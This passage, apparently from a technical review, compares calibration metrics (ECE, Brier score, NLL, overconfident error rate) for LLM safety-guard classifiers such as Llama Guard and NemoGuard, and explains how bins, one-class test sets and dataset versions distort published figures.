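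Among general-purpose models, Hu could compute an ECE for GPT-4.1 mini (14.6%) but not for GPT-5.4 mini, whose interface hides the token probabilities. Hu left that table cell blank instead of filling it with the model's stated confidence.

### Three measures besides ECE

Let $p_i$ be the probability of "unsafe" that a guard gives to text i, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the text is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are averages over n texts:

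$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

They treat confident mistakes very differently.

| Probability given to the correct label | Brier penalty | NLL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

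The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the NLL penalty has no upper limit. Neither measure needs bins, and both are lowest, on average, when every text gets its true probability. So a classifier that gives every text the same score can reach zero on either measure only if all the labels are the same, although it can reach an ECE of zero with mixed labels.

The best constant prediction is a useful baseline for the Brier score. If a share π of the texts is unsafe, a classifier that gives every text a probability π of being unsafe has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.11 on ToxicChat and 0.25 on XSTest. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be poor on ToxicChat, where it barely beats the baseline, but good on XSTest.

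Lek and colleagues add the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all test texts that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. If a guard classifies 1,000 texts, 900 of them with more than 90% confidence, and gets 80 of those 900 wrong, its overconfident error rate is 8% (80/1,000), although 8.9% of its confident verdicts are wrong (80/900). The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on a sharp cut-off. A high enough temperature would lower every confidence score below 90% and reduce the rate to zero without correcting any verdicts.

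None of these measures directly shows how well a guard works for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, so Na measured the share of harmful texts a guard still catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, the reasoning guard whose scores were nearly all at zero or one kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard

In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), 12.74% and 12.63%, but their average negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are 1.69 and 0.50.

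| Confidence in every verdict | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.0% | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| 99.9999% | 12.0% | 0.120 | 1.66 |

Only NLL clearly separates the two, because a mistake at 99.9999% confidence costs three times as much as one at 99%.

Llama Guard 4's results fit the second pattern. Its Brier score, 12.65 on a scale of 100, almost equals its ECE, as expected for a guard whose scores are nearly all zero or one, because both numbers are then close to the error rate. If about 12.7% of its verdicts are wrong and those mistakes account for nearly all of the mean loss of 1.69, the average loss per mistake is 1.69 / 0.127, or about 13.3, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct label.

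Mistakes this extreme are hard to correct afterwards. Suppose a guard wrongly flags a text with log-odds of 13.3. Adjusting the score for traffic that is 5% unsafe instead of 50% subtracts 2.9, so the guard's confidence that the text is unsafe stays above 99.99%. Dividing the original log-odds by a temperature of 6 would reduce that confidence to about 90%, but would also lower the guard's confidence in correct verdicts.

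Limited numerical precision can round a tiny probability to zero, and a single example whose correct label has a probability of zero makes the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) infinite. Evaluators avoid this by setting a minimum probability. The largest possible penalty for one example is 13.8 with a minimum of one in a million and 27.6 with a minimum of one in a trillion, so a guard with many extreme mistakes could have twice the NLL under the lower minimum.

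The choice of measure also changes how other guards rank. The next table shows where seven of the study's 13 guards rank among all 13, with 1 as the best.

| Guard model | By ECE | By Brier score | By NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7 | 9 | 13 |
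| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 6 | 6 |

LLaDA-Guard leads on all three metrics, which makes its first place more convincing than a small lead in ECE alone would. ShieldGemma 9B ranks between third and eighth, depending on the metric.

### Bins and small samples

The choice of bin count can completely hide calibration errors. Suppose a guard makes 100 verdicts with 94% confidence, of which 99 are right, and 100 with 99% confidence, of which 94 are right. With 15 bins of equal width, all 200 verdicts fall into the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 96.5%, so the ECE is zero. With 30 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 5%. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because opposite errors cancel within a bin but not between bins.

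Using more bins doesn't always improve the estimate, because each bin then holds fewer texts and chance affects the result more. The table shows the approximate average ECE measured for a perfectly calibrated guard with the usual 15 bins.

| Test texts | All confidences near 97% | Confidences spread evenly over the bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

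On a set of 100 texts, a perfectly calibrated guard with varied scores would have a measured calibration error close to the 10% that Liu and colleagues treat as poor. This upward bias is smaller for guards that give nearly every verdict the same high confidence, so they look better by comparison on small test sets. A difference of two or three points between such a guard and one with varied scores may come from this bias alone.

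Hu calculated the main ECE in Safety-Flag by pooling all seven datasets, about 1,400 items, instead of averaging seven estimates from smaller samples. Repeating the calculation with equal numbers of items in each bin did not change the models' ranking. To estimate uncertainty, Hu drew 2,000 bootstrap samples from the test items, with replacement, and recomputed the ECE for each. The intervals for the best and worst calibrated models did not overlap.

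Ranking models by calibration takes more data than ranking them by classification performance. When Hu ranked the models on smaller samples, the F1 ranking from about 100 items per dataset had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the full-data ranking. For ECE, the correlation reached only 0.95 with about 150 items.

When evaluators pool datasets, overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another, so they need the calibration figure for each dataset as well as the pooled one.

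### Test sets with one kind of text

On a test set with only unsafe prompts, such as SimpleSafetyTests, every "unsafe" verdict is correct. If a guard flags all the prompts, its ECE is 100% minus its mean confidence, so a lower ECE means only that the guard was more confident. A program that labeled every prompt "unsafe" with 100% confidence would have an ECE of zero, better than any of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested. The same program would have an ECE of 87% on ToxicChat, which also contains safe prompts.

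PHTest has the opposite problem because all its prompts are harmless. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the largest ShieldGemma correctly passed 98% of them, yet its ECE was 12.1%. Overconfidence can explain at most 2 of those points, so at least 10 come from too little confidence in correct verdicts. This low confidence may not be a fault, because some similar-looking prompts in ordinary traffic would be harmful, and a well-calibrated guard should have some doubt about prompts of this kind.

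PHTest also produced the near-tie between Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard, whose ECEs on it are 7.0% and 30.5%, respectively. Over the other six datasets, Llama Guard 4 averages 13.7% and NemoGuard averages 9.7%, so NemoGuard is better calibrated on datasets with both kinds of text.

One-class sets are good tests of recall or false alarms, and evaluators should report the results as recall or false-alarm rates. To measure calibration, they could add safe prompts to SimpleSafetyTests or harmful prompts to PHTest, matching the style of the existing prompts, and compute the ECE on the mixture.

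### Two audits of the same guards

Liu et al. and Lek et al. both tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on five of the same datasets. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9 | 7.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 8.0 |
| XSTest | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
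| BeaverTails | 32.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 25.3 | 7.4 | 23.3 | 6.0 |

The later audit reports the lower figure in all ten pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap on SafeRLHF is by far the largest for Llama Guard 3 and probably has a separate cause.

The two teams used different parts of SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues report randomly sampling 2,000 responses from the test split, and they cut responses at a maximum length of 500. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, then sampled 1,000 prompt-response pairs from these. F1 scores from three reports suggest that the name "SafeRLHF" can refer to very different tests.

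| Guard model | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Lek and colleagues | *YuFeng-XGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 70.5 | 89.7 | 90.9 |

On BeaverTails, by contrast, all three reports give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of about 68, so the guard itself performed consistently. The Qwen Team's version of SafeRLHF must differ in its texts, its labels or its share of unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues may have used a similar version. If their ECE of 25.3% mostly reflects overconfidence, Llama Guard 3 got at least about a quarter of the responses wrong, whereas an F1 of 88.6 on a balanced set allows at most 13% errors.

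The sample that Liu and colleagues used has exactly 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe responses. A random draw would produce an exact tie only about 2% of the time, even from a balanced source, so the team probably sampled by class or in pairs. SafeRLHF also records which of two responses is safer. If an evaluator counted the less safe response as unsafe even when both were harmless, guards would appear to make many more mistakes. It is only a guess that this happened in either study.

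XSTest is better for comparing the audits' methods because it is a fixed set of 450 short prompts, so neither sampling nor the length limits can explain why the ECE was 13.9% in the earlier audit and 7.7% in the later one. Llama Guard 3 was about equally accurate in both, with about 90% of verdicts correct in the earlier audit and at least 88% in the later one, judging by its F1. The difference must therefore lie mainly in the confidence scores or in how the teams binned them. The earlier audit's ECE is larger than its error rate, so some correct verdicts must have had too little confidence.

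Three causes are possible, and the papers do not settle which is right:

- The prompt template may differ. Lek and colleagues applied each guard's official chat template, while Liu and colleagues took instructions from the model cards and put them in their own code. If a template expects a line break before the verdict, reading the logits one position too early could give less extreme scores.
- The probability may differ. Liu and colleagues renormalise over the two label words. Lek and colleagues explain how they score texts with LLaDA-Guard, but not how they turned the other guards' outputs into probabilities.
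- The bins may differ. Liu and colleagues used 15, and Lek and colleagues do not state a number. This could account for part of the gap, but a modest change in the number of bins seems unlikely to nearly halve the error.

Running both teams' code on the 450 XSTest prompts and comparing the scores prompt by prompt would probably identify the cause within an hour. Until someone does this, the two audits' ECEs cannot be compared, even for the same weights.

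### What to report with an ECE

Most of these problems would be easy to detect if evaluators published a few more facts alongside each ECE.

| Fact to report | Problem that it would expose |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, filtering, sample and source of the labels | Llama Guard 3's ECE on SafeRLHF is 25.3% in one audit and 7.4% in another |
| Numbers of safe and unsafe texts, and the error rate on each | A program that flags everything has an ECE of zero on SimpleSafetyTests |
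| Prompt template, label words, token position and treatment of any third label | Llama Guard 3's ECE on the same XSTest prompts nearly doubles between audits |
| Whether the score covers all harm or only the leading category | YuFeng-XGuard can pass a text with a 70% total probability of harm |
| Number and type of bins, and an interval for the ECE | A perfectly calibrated guard can have a measured ECE of 9% on 100 texts |
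| NLL, with the minimum probability used, and the Brier score | Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have equal ECEs but very different confident mistakes |
| Results for each dataset as well as the average | One set of harmless prompts creates the tie between those two guards |
| Threshold or mode, fixed before testing | Qwen3Guard's average F1 falls from 90 to 86 with one mode throughout |
| Sources of the tuning data and of any data used to fit a temperature | YuFeng-XGuard loses its lead on responses without S-Eval |

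A release can cover much of this list by publishing the guard's score and the correct label for every test item, as Hu does for Safety-Flag. Readers can then choose their own bins, leave out a dataset, or calculate the NLL. Meta could do the same for its private test set without revealing the texts, since none of these calculations requires them.
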